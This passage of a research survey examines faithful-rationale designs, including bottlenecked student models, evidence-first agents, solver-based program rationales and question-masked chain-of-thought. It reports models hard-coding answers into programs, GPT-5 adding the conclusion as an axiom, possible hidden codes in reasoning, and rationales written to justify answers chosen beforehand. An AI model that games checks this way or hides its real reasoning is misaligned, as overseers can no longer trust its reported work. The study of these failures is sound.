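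A developer could treat disagreement between the student and the full-passage model as a warning. The two agreed on 74% of QuoRef questions, and when they did, their answer exactly matched the reference 88% of the time. When they disagreed, the full-passage model was right 58% of the time. But the full-passage model's confidence was at least as good a signal of doubtful answers, and it requires no rationale.

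### Whether the spans support the answers

Eisenstein and colleagues also used a separate model to test whether each rationale entailed the answer given. On QuoRef, 64% of the student's answers passed, compared with 47% for the teacher with markup and 36% for the teacher without it. On SQuAD, 81% of the student's answers passed, compared with 76% of the teacher's. When the researchers shuffled the rationales, fewer than 1% passed, so the test was not simply lenient.

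The bottleneck may not explain all of this difference, because the student trained only on spans from which the teacher could roughly recover the correct answer. On QuoRef, more than a third of the student's answers still lacked a span that the judge accepted, even though the answering step received nothing from the passage except the span. Either the judge missed the support or the student got the answer from something other than the span.

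In the rater study from the first section, plain highlights were associated with raters finishing each batch 21 seconds faster, and annotated highlights with 36 seconds faster, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Raters' odds of judging an answer correctly were about 27% higher with plain highlights and 17% higher with annotated ones, also not a significant difference. The notes clearly helped the student answer, but there is no good evidence that they helped people more than plain highlights did. The test also used only questions on which the full-passage model and both versions of the student gave the same answer, so raters never judged a case in which the bottleneck had changed the answer.

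### What "honest" covers

Eisenstein and colleagues call the student honest because its rationale is a bottleneck between the passage and the answer, and they call the teacher untrusted because it has no such constraint. "Honest" here describes how the answer was produced, so an honest student could still write false notes or select a misleading span.

Hiding the question from the markup step stops the student from manipulating its notes to suit a particular question. For example, it cannot add "[Astarte, who revived Eshmun]" because someone has asked about the revival. The notes may still be wrong.

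Hiding the question from the selection step as well would usually reduce accuracy too much. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had the language model gpt-6-luna keep a quarter of the sentences in 300 passages from MultiRC and then judge candidate answers. It judged 77% correctly when it had selected sentences for that question, and 67% when it had selected them without the question, which was no better than after random deletion. It judged 89% correctly with the full text, and rejecting every candidate would have scored about 56%.

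Selecting text without seeing the question can work better if the method picks individual words rather than whole sentences. LLMLingua-2, a compression method that ignores the question, beat random sentence deletion by 12.5 points at the same length. It did so partly by dropping words like "the" and "of", which leaves text that a person would find awkward to read as a rationale. Markup avoids this problem because it deletes nothing.

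The student's selection step does receive the question, so it can still act as a dominant selector.

A program can at least check whether the span appears in the annotated passage. When capitals, spaces and punctuation are ignored, 92.3% of the student's spans on QuoRef and 90.6% on SQuAD matched a continuous stretch of that passage. The rest differed because the student writes the span out and nothing forces it to copy exactly. But this check doesn't catch mistakes in the notes. If the markup step had written "the grieving goddess [Venus]", a span containing those words would pass.

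Another check is to delete the notes and compare what remains with the original text. On QuoRef, the two matched in about 97% of sentences but only 73% of whole passages. Most mismatches were small slips, such as a missing full stop. This check detects changes to the original text, but again doesn't test whether the notes are true.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared the student's markup with sentences that people had rewritten to stand alone. About two-thirds of what the student added matched the human versions, but the student supplied only about a fifth of what people had added. The notes that did not match were not necessarily false, since people had replaced expressions directly, while the student added notes in brackets. Some recent systems avoid the issue by adding nothing. For example, the extraction prompts in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system for questions about research papers, forbid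 any change to the original wording.

### Habits the student can inherit

The filter on the training data keeps rationales that lead to the right answer, but a rationale can do that without being true. Suppose PaLM had annotated the last "him" in the Eshmun sentence as "[Damascius]", the philosopher who recorded the myth. The answer would still have been "Astarte", so the example would have passed both checks and the student would have been trained on a false annotation. Eisenstein and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers constrain the markup only weakly.

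The student's markup resembles its teacher's. On QuoRef, PaLM added 2.1 notes per sentence and the student added 2.0, and their notes were nearly the same length. Both sometimes explained a name with a vaguer description. PaLM wrote "Velázquez's [the artist] visits" in an article on a painting, and the student wrote "Rakoto Frah's [the artist] troupe". These notes are harmless, and two examples don't prove that the student inherited the habit. But the student learned markup only from PaLM, and the filter doesn't remove useless notes unless they spoil the answer.

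A bias in selecting rationales could matter more. To build the worked examples in PaLM's prompts, Eisenstein and colleagues automatically chose the sentence worded most like the question from those that contained the correct answer. Such a sentence may not support the answer. For example, an earlier sentence in the myth describes Astarte seeing Eshmun while he was hunting. It does not mention the revival, but a model asked who revived Eshmun might well guess "Astarte" because hers is the only other name there. PaLM could then have quoted that sentence and passed both checks, and the student would have learned to treat such sentences as rationales.

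The filter may also teach the student to add details that are missing from its rationale. If a span contains only "Velázquez", PaLM's answer of "Velázquez" passes, but the student is trained to answer "Diego Velázquez". This may be one reason the student often made up details when a span lacked the necessary information.

The bottleneck stops none of these habits. It only keeps the rest of the passage from the answering step. False notes and poorly chosen spans still reach that step because they are part of the rationale, and a tendency to guess is in the student's weights.

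### Answers from memory

The student could also recall an answer from its earlier training. To test for this, Eisenstein and colleagues swapped names in SQuAD passages and in the correct answers, for example replacing Winston Churchill with Patti Smith. A model that relied on memory would keep answering "Winston Churchill". F1 fell by only 3 to 4 points for all models, and exact match changed little. Some of the drop may be due to swaps that made sentences ungrammatical.

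So the models mostly used the passage when it contained the answer. The test gives less evidence about what the student does when its span lacks the answer, and in those cases the student tended to make things up.

Testing a model without any evidence gives a better idea of how much it already knows. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to extract evidence from retrieved passages. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the larger model gave an exact match 64.8% of the time with extracted evidence and 65.3% with the full passages. The untrained version scored 47.3% with no evidence. Readers can therefore infer little about the displayed evidence from many of the correct answers on TriviaQA.

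Yao and colleagues found a similar gap on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They selected sentences for one claim and then tested other claims about the same document. Selecting sentences this way raised the share of correct labels by 25.2 percentage points compared with random deletion. But they detected no gain when they scored each answer by whether the remaining text supported it.

*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces guessing to a gap in the usual training data. If every training example contains enough evidence, a model that guesses when evidence is missing has the same training loss as one that declines to answer, so training does not favor the model that declines. The honest student's data has much the same gap, because the filter removed examples in which the rationale failed to produce roughly the right answer.

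Their remedy is to train on three versions of each question. With q for the question, g for the correct answer and a₀ for the reply "Insufficient information.", the loss is

L = ℓ(g; q, C⁺) + α ℓ(g; q, C±) + γ ℓ(a₀; q, C⁰),

where ℓ is the negative log-probability of the desired reply. C⁺ contains the supporting documents, C± adds distracting ones, and C⁰ contains only the distracting ones. The main experiments used α = 1 and γ = 0.5.

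With γ set to zero, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 66.1% of supported questions correctly, averaged over four datasets, but also answered every unsupported question. With the third term included, it answered no unsupported questions and still answered 66.1% of supported ones correctly. The distracting documents had to concern the same question. When Li and colleagues used documents from other questions for C⁰, the model still answered 67% of unsupported questions.

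The same training could probably make the honest student guess less. However, these tests removed all the supporting documents, and the student may find it harder to recognize that a sentence is insufficient when it describes Rakoto Frah's medal but omits the country. The training also wouldn't teach the student to detect a false note that supports the answer.

### Evidence first, answer later

Recent systems have applied the same design to language-model agents. Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, describe an agent that receives a question and the titles of ten or twenty paragraphs, then reads up to six of them one at a time. It keeps lists of what it has concluded and what it still needs to find. A program copies every sentence the agent reads into a store that the agent cannot edit. At the end, a fresh call to the same model receives only the question and the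 stored sentences, not the agent's lists or proposed answer.

Exact copying removes two weaknesses of the honest student, since the answerer receives no model-written notes or inexact quotations. Copying whole paragraphs also keeps most pronouns near the names they refer to.

Diehl and Lim tested two models on three datasets of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, using 1,000 questions from each. The table compares F1 scores for an ordinary agent that answers as it reads, the evidence-first system, and a single call that receives every paragraph.

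| Model and dataset | Ordinary agent | Evidence first | Every paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 64.4 | 72.6 | 72.1 |
| Haiku 4.5, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.7 | 70.2 | 64.6 |
| Haiku 4.5, MuSiQue | 40.8 | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, HotpotQA | 56.2 | 74.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 42.1 | 74.9 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, MuSiQue | 34.4 | 57.5 | 57.8 |

The gains over the ordinary agent come partly from formatting. On MuSiQue, counting only questions where both systems gave readable outputs removes a fifth of the questions and shrinks Haiku's gain from 11.2 points to 3.8. The comparison with the last column is more useful for judging the bottleneck. Selecting evidence raised F1 by about 6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and lowered it by 3 on HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, while the other three differences were inconclusive. The 3-point loss is much smaller than the student's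 12-point loss on QuoRef, but the system needed almost five model calls per question instead of one.

Withholding the agent's reasoning from the fresh call can prevent a mistake from carrying over. In one illustrative run, the agent was asked to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. It had read that his mother was Eleanor de Bohun and that Eleanor's sister was Mary de Bohun, but it proposed the wrong person. The fresh call correctly answered Mary.

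In a larger test, the agent had to search 5.2 million Wikipedia paragraphs. Across 909 runs with GPT-4.1 Mini, the agent's own answers averaged an F1 of 43.6, while the fresh call's answers, based on the same evidence, averaged 64.8. Some of the gain may come from better wording, since F1 counts matching words.

The agent's reasoning still affects the answer through its choice of paragraphs, as Diehl and Lim acknowledge. In the main tests, the agent had missed at least one necessary paragraph for 45% of the answers that failed to match exactly. Supplying the missing paragraphs corrected 27% of these, while repeating the call with the same evidence corrected about 1%. The system checks that the sentences it cites exist, but not that they support the claim.

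A producer designed to decide on an answer first can score just as well. *Highlight & Summarize* (Cherubin and Paverd, 2025) hides the question from the answerer, which receives only passages copied from the documents and has to guess what the user asked. In one version, the producer first answers the question and then looks for text to support that answer. On questions about invented people and events, which a model could not have memorized, this version was right 95% of the time, compared with 94% for a system whose answerer received both the question and the documents.

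About a tenth of the questions had no answer in the document. The version that answered first declined only 1% of these, while the ordinary system declined 24%. Answering first may make the producer more likely to cite passages that don't support an answer, but that can't fully explain the low rate, because a version that wrote its answer and then its extracts in a single call declined 40%. A smaller producer, fine-tuned to extract passages, declined 99% of the unanswerable questions but led to correct answers on only about 61% of the others.

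## A program as the rationale: a model translates, a solver computes

A trained answerer can learn unintended behaviors, such as reading a private code or guessing when evidence is missing. Some systems avoid this by using ordinary software as the answerer. A language model translates the question into a program or a set of logical formulas, and a deterministic solver computes the answer from that. The solver may be a Python interpreter that runs the program, or a tool that searches for values satisfying the formulas.

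*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) applied this design to four types of task. In the translation stage, a language model splits the question into smaller steps and writes them in a mixture of English and code. In the problem-solving stage, a solver suited to the task runs the code and returns the answer.

| Task type | Benchmarks | Solver | Relative gain in accuracy |
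|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | GSM8K and four others | Python interpreter | 6.3% |
| Questions needing several facts or steps | StrategyQA, Date Understanding, Sports Understanding | Datalog (a logic language) or Python | 5.5% |
| Planning a robot's actions | SayCan | Planner for PDDL, a planning language | 3.4% |
| Working out family relationships | CLUTRR | Rule-based inference program | 21.4% |

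The last column compares the design with ordinary chain-of-thought. The gains are relative, so 6.3% would raise an accuracy of 70% to about 74.4%. Translation did better on nine of the ten benchmarks. Language models of that period often made errors in long calculations that a Python interpreter does not make.

### Where these systems stand now

Models that reason at length have since removed much of that advantage. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on scheduling, travel and logic puzzles. In about two-thirds of the 24 model-dataset pairings, the models did better by solving the problem directly than by writing a program for it. When the researchers examined 80 examples by hand, most of the errors in meaning came from wrongly stated constraints. One program, for instance, had a meeting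 time of 9:16 instead of the required 9:18, and a solver would accept either number.

Accuracy still falls as problems grow. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on meeting-planning problems. They found that 70% of the models' programs were correct on the smallest third of the problems and 51% on the largest third.

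Accuracy also depends on the formal language. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) compared two on BoardgameQA, a test of reasoning with conflicting rules. It reports 82.1% accuracy with a language designed for rules that have exceptions and 60.1% with a general constraint solver, although the constraint solver did better on large logic puzzles.

### What the solver adds

When a solver s replaces the trained network, the answer is a fixed function of the rationale, y = s(r). The solver has no learned weights, so it cannot learn that a pixel in one corner means "3", as the answerer in the digit experiment did, or use a memorized fact, such as who revived Eshmun. Anyone can rerun the program and inspect every intermediate value.

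A question may still depend on facts it doesn't state, such as whether people can ride horses. The producer then has to write those facts into the program. They may be false, but a reader can see and dispute them.

All this applies only to the code, because a Python interpreter ignores comments. A comment may describe a different calculation from the one that runs. The solver must also run. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal contracts, found that language models sometimes gave a plausible verdict without running the solver on the formulas.

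The remaining weakness is the translation. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system for logic problems and claims its reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Lyu and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the second stage, and that how the model produces its translation remains opaque.

### One problem, three programs

Here is an invented problem. A shop buys 3 packs of canvas bags, with 4 bags in each pack, at $2 a bag. It sells all the bags at $5 each. What is its profit?

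A correct translation gives 36:

```
bags = 3 * 4
cost = bags * 2
answer = bags * 5 - cost
```

A plausible mistranslation treats $2 as the price of a pack and gives 54:

```
bags = 3 * 4
cost = 3 * 2
answer = bags * 5 - cost
```

In the third program, the model has already worked out the profit in its reasoning and only reports it:

```
answer = 36
```

| Program | Solver | Type checker | Human reader |
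|---|---|---|---|
| Correct translation | Runs it | Passes it | Accepts it |
| Price per pack | Runs it | Passes it | Can catch it by comparing the cost line with the question |
| Number only | Runs it | Passes it | Catches it at a glance |

A solver stops if the code is malformed, and some solvers also report contradictory constraints. None of these programs has either fault. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives a similar example in logic, where reversing a "greater than" sign changes the meaning but leaves formulas the solver can still satisfy. According to the same paper, Amazon Web Services has deployed policy checks that use this kind of translation.

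A type checker tests whether the parts of a program fit together, for example by rejecting a number multiplied by a name. A stricter one could track units and reject packs multiplied by dollars per bag. But a model that misread a per-bag price as a per-pack price would probably label it as dollars per pack, so the units would agree.

Comparing the output with the correct answer would catch the second program but not the third. The error in the second program may not come from misreading the problem. A model that had already selected 54 for some other reason could have written the same code to produce it, which would make the model a dominant selector.

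### How often translations go wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the translation step on its own. They collected 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks and had eight systems translate them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean's type checker can confirm that a translated statement is well formed, but not that it matches the textbook. The researchers therefore accepted a translation only if it passed the type checker and two language models each rated its faithfulness to the textbook at least 9 out of 10.

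The most capable system tested was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read error messages. It produced 198 translations that compiled (87.2%), but only 131 (57.7%) also passed the judges. Three people reviewed the 67 rejected translations, and a majority found 54 of them unfaithful. So at least 24% of the original statements were translated into valid Lean with the wrong meaning.

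One of these statements was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. In the textbook, the matrices were implicitly invertible. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix met every condition in the translation but did not contain the identity. One of the three human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10. A reader who could easily spot the wrong price of a bag may miss an error like this.

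Error messages helped the agent write valid code more than they helped it preserve the meaning. When GPT-5.2 had no other tools, access to Lean's feedback raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number the judges accepted from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. Many systems revise their code in the same way. *SymbolLKG* (2026), for example, describes a loop that returns error messages to the model until the code runs or time runs out.

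Newer models seem to make far fewer mistakes. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of these translations, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found translation errors in 4 of the 54. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes. The true error rate may be higher, since the review did not cover the accepted translations and Claude was partly reviewing its own work. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have trained on them.

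### Translating back

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a four-step check that doesn't require a correct translation to compare against.

1. A model translates a rule into a logical formula.
2. In a separate call, the model translates the formula back into English, without seeing the original rule.
3. In a third call, it translates that English into a second formula.
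4. A solver looks for any case in which the two formulas differ. If none exists, the rule passes.

They tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law. Between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the area of law. The pass rate rose to between 79% and 95% when a model located and repaired the faulty step.

One of the researchers then compared 25 rules with their formulas, without knowing which had passed. The formula was not fully faithful for 1 of the 14 rules that passed and 3 of the 11 that failed, and all four faults were minor. The sample is small, but it suggests that most failures are false alarms.

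This is partly because the check ignores the original rule and tests only whether the first formula stays the same when translated into English and back. A faithful formula can therefore fail because the English was clumsy, while a wrong formula can pass if the English describes it clearly. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses a condition dropped from both formulas. The second bag program, for example, would translate into English as "each pack costs $2", which leads to the same program again.

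Comparing the English version with the original question could reveal the mistake, but someone has to judge whether the two texts mean the same thing. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a case where a language model was the judge. A manual check found that 67% of the translations were accurate, far fewer than the model had reported. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that translating back can also hide the original error.

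Another option is to generate several translations independently and compare their answers, but this fails when the translations share a misreading. *ACED* (2026) describes a real problem about profit on canvas bags in which 15 of 16 programs treated the price of a bag as the price of a pack. In a problem about a road trip, all 16 subtracted one day of driving instead of four. In both cases, the programs led the system to abandon a correct answer. These examples were selected because they failed, so they don't show how common shared misreadings are.

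*FOL-Proof* (2026) avoids errors shared between models by using a fixed grammar to derive a sentence's possible readings. It certifies a formula if the formula is logically equivalent to at least one of those readings, and can abstain when the result is inconclusive. But if a sentence is ambiguous, a formula for the unintended reading can also pass.

### Answers written into the program

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues also measured how often a model solves the problem before writing a program to solve it. They collected 2,000 programs and the reasoning that preceded them, for tasks such as arranging meetings and stacking blocks. They had instructed the models to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of the reasoning texts the model tried out or ruled out possible values, and 77% contained a complete answer.

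Most programs then computed the answer again from the constraints. A language-model judge found that 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran took something from the answer in the reasoning. In 47 of these the answer was hard-coded, like the bare 36 above. Another 88 computed the answer but had some of the model's decisions fixed in the code. The other 28 did a real search, but in an order chosen to return the model's answer. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 of the 47 hard-coded programs, all in Python for meeting plans.

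All 26 programs that hard-coded a right answer passed the usual test, which checks the program's output. When the reasoning had reached a wrong answer, none of the 19 hard-coded programs was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that computed the answer afresh. But 37 of those 84 printed the same wrong answer as the reasoning, perhaps because the model had misunderstood the problem both times.

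In logic problems, assuming the conclusion is the equivalent of hard-coding. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this in Lean proofs that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 303 problems. They found no systematic sign of it when a model wrote the translation and proof together. When they fixed the translation first and asked for the proof separately, GPT-5 added axioms in 105 of the cases they analyzed, and in 59 of these the new axiom was the conclusion. A program can detect such additions by comparing the proof with the fixed translation.

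DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the fixed translation, but some of its translations were already wrong. In one single-pass attempt, it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. This interpretation appeared in its reasoning text, but the language model checking the translation did not catch it.

Warnings in the prompt reduced hard-coding more than they reduced the subtler practice of fixing some decisions in the code. With either of two warnings, the number of hard-coded meeting programs from GPT-OSS fell from 40 to one or none. The number with some decisions fixed in the code rose from 11 to 15 with one warning and fell to 7 with the other.

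Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues got better results by hiding the values from the model. They replaced names, times and places with placeholders such as "Person1" and "T1", and supplied the real values only when the program ran. On two scheduling datasets, the amount of text devoted to solving the problem fell by 97%, with no loss of accuracy. But one of the two models tested wrote 54% more reasoning per problem, apparently because it had to write a program that could handle values the model couldn't see. The method also requires problems whose values can be separated cleanly from their structure.

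The canvas-bag problem does separate in this way. Suppose the model knows only that a shop buys P packs of B bags at C dollars a bag and sells the bags at S dollars each. It cannot write `answer = 36`, but it can still write an incorrect formula such as `P * B * S - P * C`, which multiplies the purchase price per bag by the number of packs instead of the number of bags.

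## Chain-of-thought models whose answer step cannot see the question

Many questions have no natural translation into a program, so their reasoning has to stay in ordinary language and a language model has to turn it into an answer. A standard chain-of-thought model uses both the question and its reasoning when it answers, so the question can still affect the answer directly, without passing through the reasoning.

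The answer can then contradict the reasoning. One multiple-choice question asked what students could learn from looking at two fossils from different rock layers. A version of the open-weight language model Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to reason from the conditions stated in a question, wrote that students could determine the fossils' relative age, "not the exact age". It then chose the option "the exact age of the fossils". In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) attribute such answers to the direct path from question to answer, though an error in the last step would look the same.

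Viteri and colleagues delete the question before the answer step and pass on only the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues keep the question in the context but block the answer step from attending to it. Blocking attention leaves more information available to the answer step than deletion does.

### Passing on only the text

Viteri and colleagues' Markovian Transformer also limits the length of the reasoning. The limit ranged from 50 tokens for science questions to 150 for sums of fifteen numbers.

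Write x for the question, r for the reasoning and y for the correct answer. The reward for a piece of reasoning is

R = ln p_θ(y | r) − ln p₀(y | r₀),

where p_θ is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy of the original model, and r₀ is the frozen copy's own reasoning about the same question. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the frozen copy gives it 0.1, the reward is ln 8, or about 2.1.

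For each question, the model writes several versions of the reasoning, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Training also adjusts the answer step directly, because the same weights θ produce both the reasoning and the answer. A penalty discourages reasoning that the original model would have been unlikely to write.

This is joint training, which led the one-pixel selector and its answerer to develop a code. The reward itself does not require readable reasoning, and text can also carry information that a reader misses, for example in the choice between two synonyms. Viteri and colleagues expect the penalty and the general tendencies of training to keep the reasoning in plain language. They also expect the model to need the text to work through problems it cannot solve without written steps.

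The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is for a model trained the same way but with the question still visible when it answers.

| Task | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: school math problems | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge: science questions | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
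| SVAMP: short math problems | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |

Hiding the question lowered scores by about 6 points on GSM8K and 13 on MMLU. The other differences between the last two columns are within the margin of error.

The gains over the first column probably overstate how much the reasoning improved, because part of what the model learned was to reach an answer within the length limit. In one GSM8K problem, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference. The untrained model's text ended at the equation 10x = 120. On one of the sums, it used the whole limit on general advice about adding numbers. The method also failed on the sums with a smaller model, Qwen3 4B, which training raised from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but only from 0% to 0.5% on the sums.

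After training, Llama divided 120 by 10, subtracted the result from 120 and wrote that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more. The answer step then only had to copy "108". A reader can check the arithmetic, but the model did all of it while it still had access to the question, before the bottleneck applied.

### Damaging the reasoning and changing the reader

Viteri and colleagues tested whether the answers depended on the reasoning by deleting tokens from it, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off the beginning or end. With these changes, the model that could not see the question lost on average 25.0 percentage points more accuracy on ARC-Challenge than the model that could. The difference was 11.2 points on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU.

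On the sums, the model that could not see the question lost 1.5 points less than the model that could. Replacing a fifth of the characters in the written working for these sums eliminated about half of the correct answers in both models, so the model that could see the question was also relying on its working.

The larger losses are expected from the design, since a model that cannot see the question has only the text to work from. They confirm that the answer step uses the text. But random deletions would also damage a code, so this test cannot distinguish a code from plain reasoning.

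Testing whether other models can use the reasoning is more informative about hidden codes. As Llama trained on GSM8K, Viteri and colleagues gave its reasoning to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, and measured the probability each then assigned to the correct answer. This probability rose for all three models along with Llama's own. GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, is unlikely to decode anything subtle, so the result is good evidence that much of the useful information is in plain language. It reveals less about how Llama reached its answers, because any model can copy "108" from a text that states it.

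Viteri and colleagues accept that the model could settle on an answer while it processes the question and then write a justification that happens to be correct. Such a model would be a dominant selector, and its text could still pass both tests. They have not yet tested the reasoning on human readers.

### Four training sets and a mask

Wang and colleagues worry that a model trained from the start to answer from its reasoning alone will write reasoning that merely gives away the answer. CASE therefore keeps the question in the context and fine-tunes the model on four sets of examples.

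| Training set | Question | Reasoning | Target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | Supports the correct answer | Correct |
| Counterfactual | Original | Argues for a different answer | The different answer |
| Biased | Adds that an MIT professor believes a wrong answer | Supports the correct answer | Correct |
| Empty | Removed | Supports the correct answer | Correct |

The counterfactual set pairs a question from the standard set with a different answer, so a model that ignores the reasoning cannot get both examples right. The biased set trains the model to ignore a misleading cue when the reasoning does not support it, and the empty set trains it to answer without the question.

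With r′ and y′ for the counterfactual reasoning and answer, and x′ for the biased question, the loss for one question is

L = −ln p(r, y | x) − ln p(y′ | x, r′) − ln p(y | x′, r) − ln p(y | r).

Only the first term trains the model to write reasoning. The other terms train only its answer, so the model learns to follow a bad argument without learning to write one.

When the trained model answers a new question, CASE also applies an attention mask. Attention gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights. The mask sets the question tokens' scores to minus infinity, so their weights are zero in every layer. The answer can still attend to the reasoning and, in multiple-choice tasks, to the options.

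### How CASE measures dependence on the reasoning

Wang and colleagues use four measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1 and each computed on 500 test questions.

| Measure | Test | Score | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Replace the reasoning with dots | Share of answers that change | Higher |
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning off after each sentence | How much of the reasoning the model needs before it settles on its final answer | Higher |
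| Controlled indirect effect | Keep the question, but substitute reasoning for another answer | Share of answers that change | Higher |
| Controlled direct effect | Keep the reasoning, but substitute a question with another answer | Share of answers that change | Lower |

The next table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy (simple science questions) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions). It also includes an ablation that uses only the training or only the mask.

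| Dataset and version | Accuracy (%) | Filler tokens | Early answering | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy: original model | 92.2 | .042 | .029 | .962 | .358 |
| ARC-Easy: training only | 94.6 | .078 | .037 | .994 | .230 |
| ARC-Easy: mask only | 93.4 | .610 | .266 | .968 | .018 |
| ARC-Easy: both | 94.4 | .636 | .281 | .976 | .002 |
| StrategyQA: original model | 60.8 | .708 | .324 | .612 | .382 |
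| StrategyQA: training only | 71.8 | .326 | .222 | .992 | .226 |
| StrategyQA: mask only | 61.0 | .706 | .588 | .636 | .470 |
| StrategyQA: both | 76.6 | .930 | .679 | .834 | .480 |

On ARC-Easy, substituting the question changed 179 of the original model's 500 answers, but only one with CASE. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points, or eleven questions. The mask accounts for most of the improvement in the direct effect and nearly all of the improvement on the filler-token and early-answering tests.

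The original model already had an indirect effect of .962 on ARC-Easy, although replacing its reasoning with dots changed only 4% of its answers. It could evidently answer most of these questions without reasoning, but it still followed reasoning that supported a different answer. A high indirect effect is therefore weak evidence that a model needed its own reasoning.

The training matters more than the mask for accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, with a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the mask alone lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 66.6%, while the mask and training together raised it to 74.8%. CASE had the best combined faithfulness score in all twelve pairings of three models and four datasets. Its accuracy averaged 74.9%, and that of the strongest alternative in each pairing averaged 74.8%.

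### Why the direct effect rose on StrategyQA

On StrategyQA, the direct effect rose from .382 to .480 instead of falling. It also rose for Qwen3-8B, from .198 to .366, but fell for the DeepSeek model. CASE masks only 80% of the question's tokens in this task, because a model that cannot see the claim may be unable to identify what it should label true or false. The direct effect might therefore seem to come through the 20% that stays visible.

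Wang and colleagues tested other amounts of masking on the trained Llama. The direct effect rose from .226 with nothing masked to .294 with half of the question masked, .480 with 80% masked and .650 with all of it masked. These results are evidence against the explanation that the visible words caused the problem, because hiding more of them should then have reduced it.

The form of the task is a more likely cause. Reasoning about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse might establish that he is a person and that people can ride horses, without repeating the claim. Those facts support "true" if the claim is that he could ride one and "false" if it is that he could not. The answer should then depend on the question, but under the direct effect measure that dependence is a fault. The version of Llama trained on StrategyQA also had a direct effect of only .022 on ARC-Easy, so the training does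 not seem to be the problem.

Wang and colleagues suggest that heavy masking makes it harder for the model to keep its true-or-false decision stable when the question changes. This probably explains part of the rise. But with the whole question masked, 65% of the answers changed, whereas a model guessing afresh each time, with no information about the new question, would change its answer at most half the time. Some information about the new question therefore seems to have reached the answer, most likely through the model's internal states.

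### What the internal states carry

As a transformer processes each token of its reasoning, it attends to the question and stores a set of numbers for that token at every layer of the network. The model later uses these numbers to produce its answer, and they can contain much more than the identity of the token. In the fossil example, the numbers stored for the word "layers" could include information from the question about those layers.

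The mask therefore makes the answer independent of the question given the states, which is weaker than independence given the text. With h for the states at the reasoning tokens, it ensures

p(y | x, h) = p(y | h), but not p(y | x, r) = p(y | r).

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They count information that travels through the states as passing through the reasoning, and they test whether the visible text supports the answer by changing that text. But a person who has only the text cannot see what the states carry from the question to the answer. FRESH avoided a similar problem by having a new classifier process the selected words from scratch.

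An experiment in *MEMENTO* (2026) shows how much information such states can hold. MEMENTO trains a model to reason in blocks, summarize each block, and then continue from the summaries with the blocks masked. The model normally computes each summary's states while it can still attend to the block. When the researchers kept the wording of the summaries but recomputed their states without the blocks, accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Since the wording was unchanged, the drop came from the change in states, though part of it may reflect the model's lack of practice with recomputed states.

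A model's hidden states can hold a better answer than its written reasoning does. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes a GSM8K test in which researchers copied the hidden state of a single reasoning token into a run where the model had written no reasoning. According to *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), such transfers can recover the correct answer even when the written reasoning ended in a wrong one.

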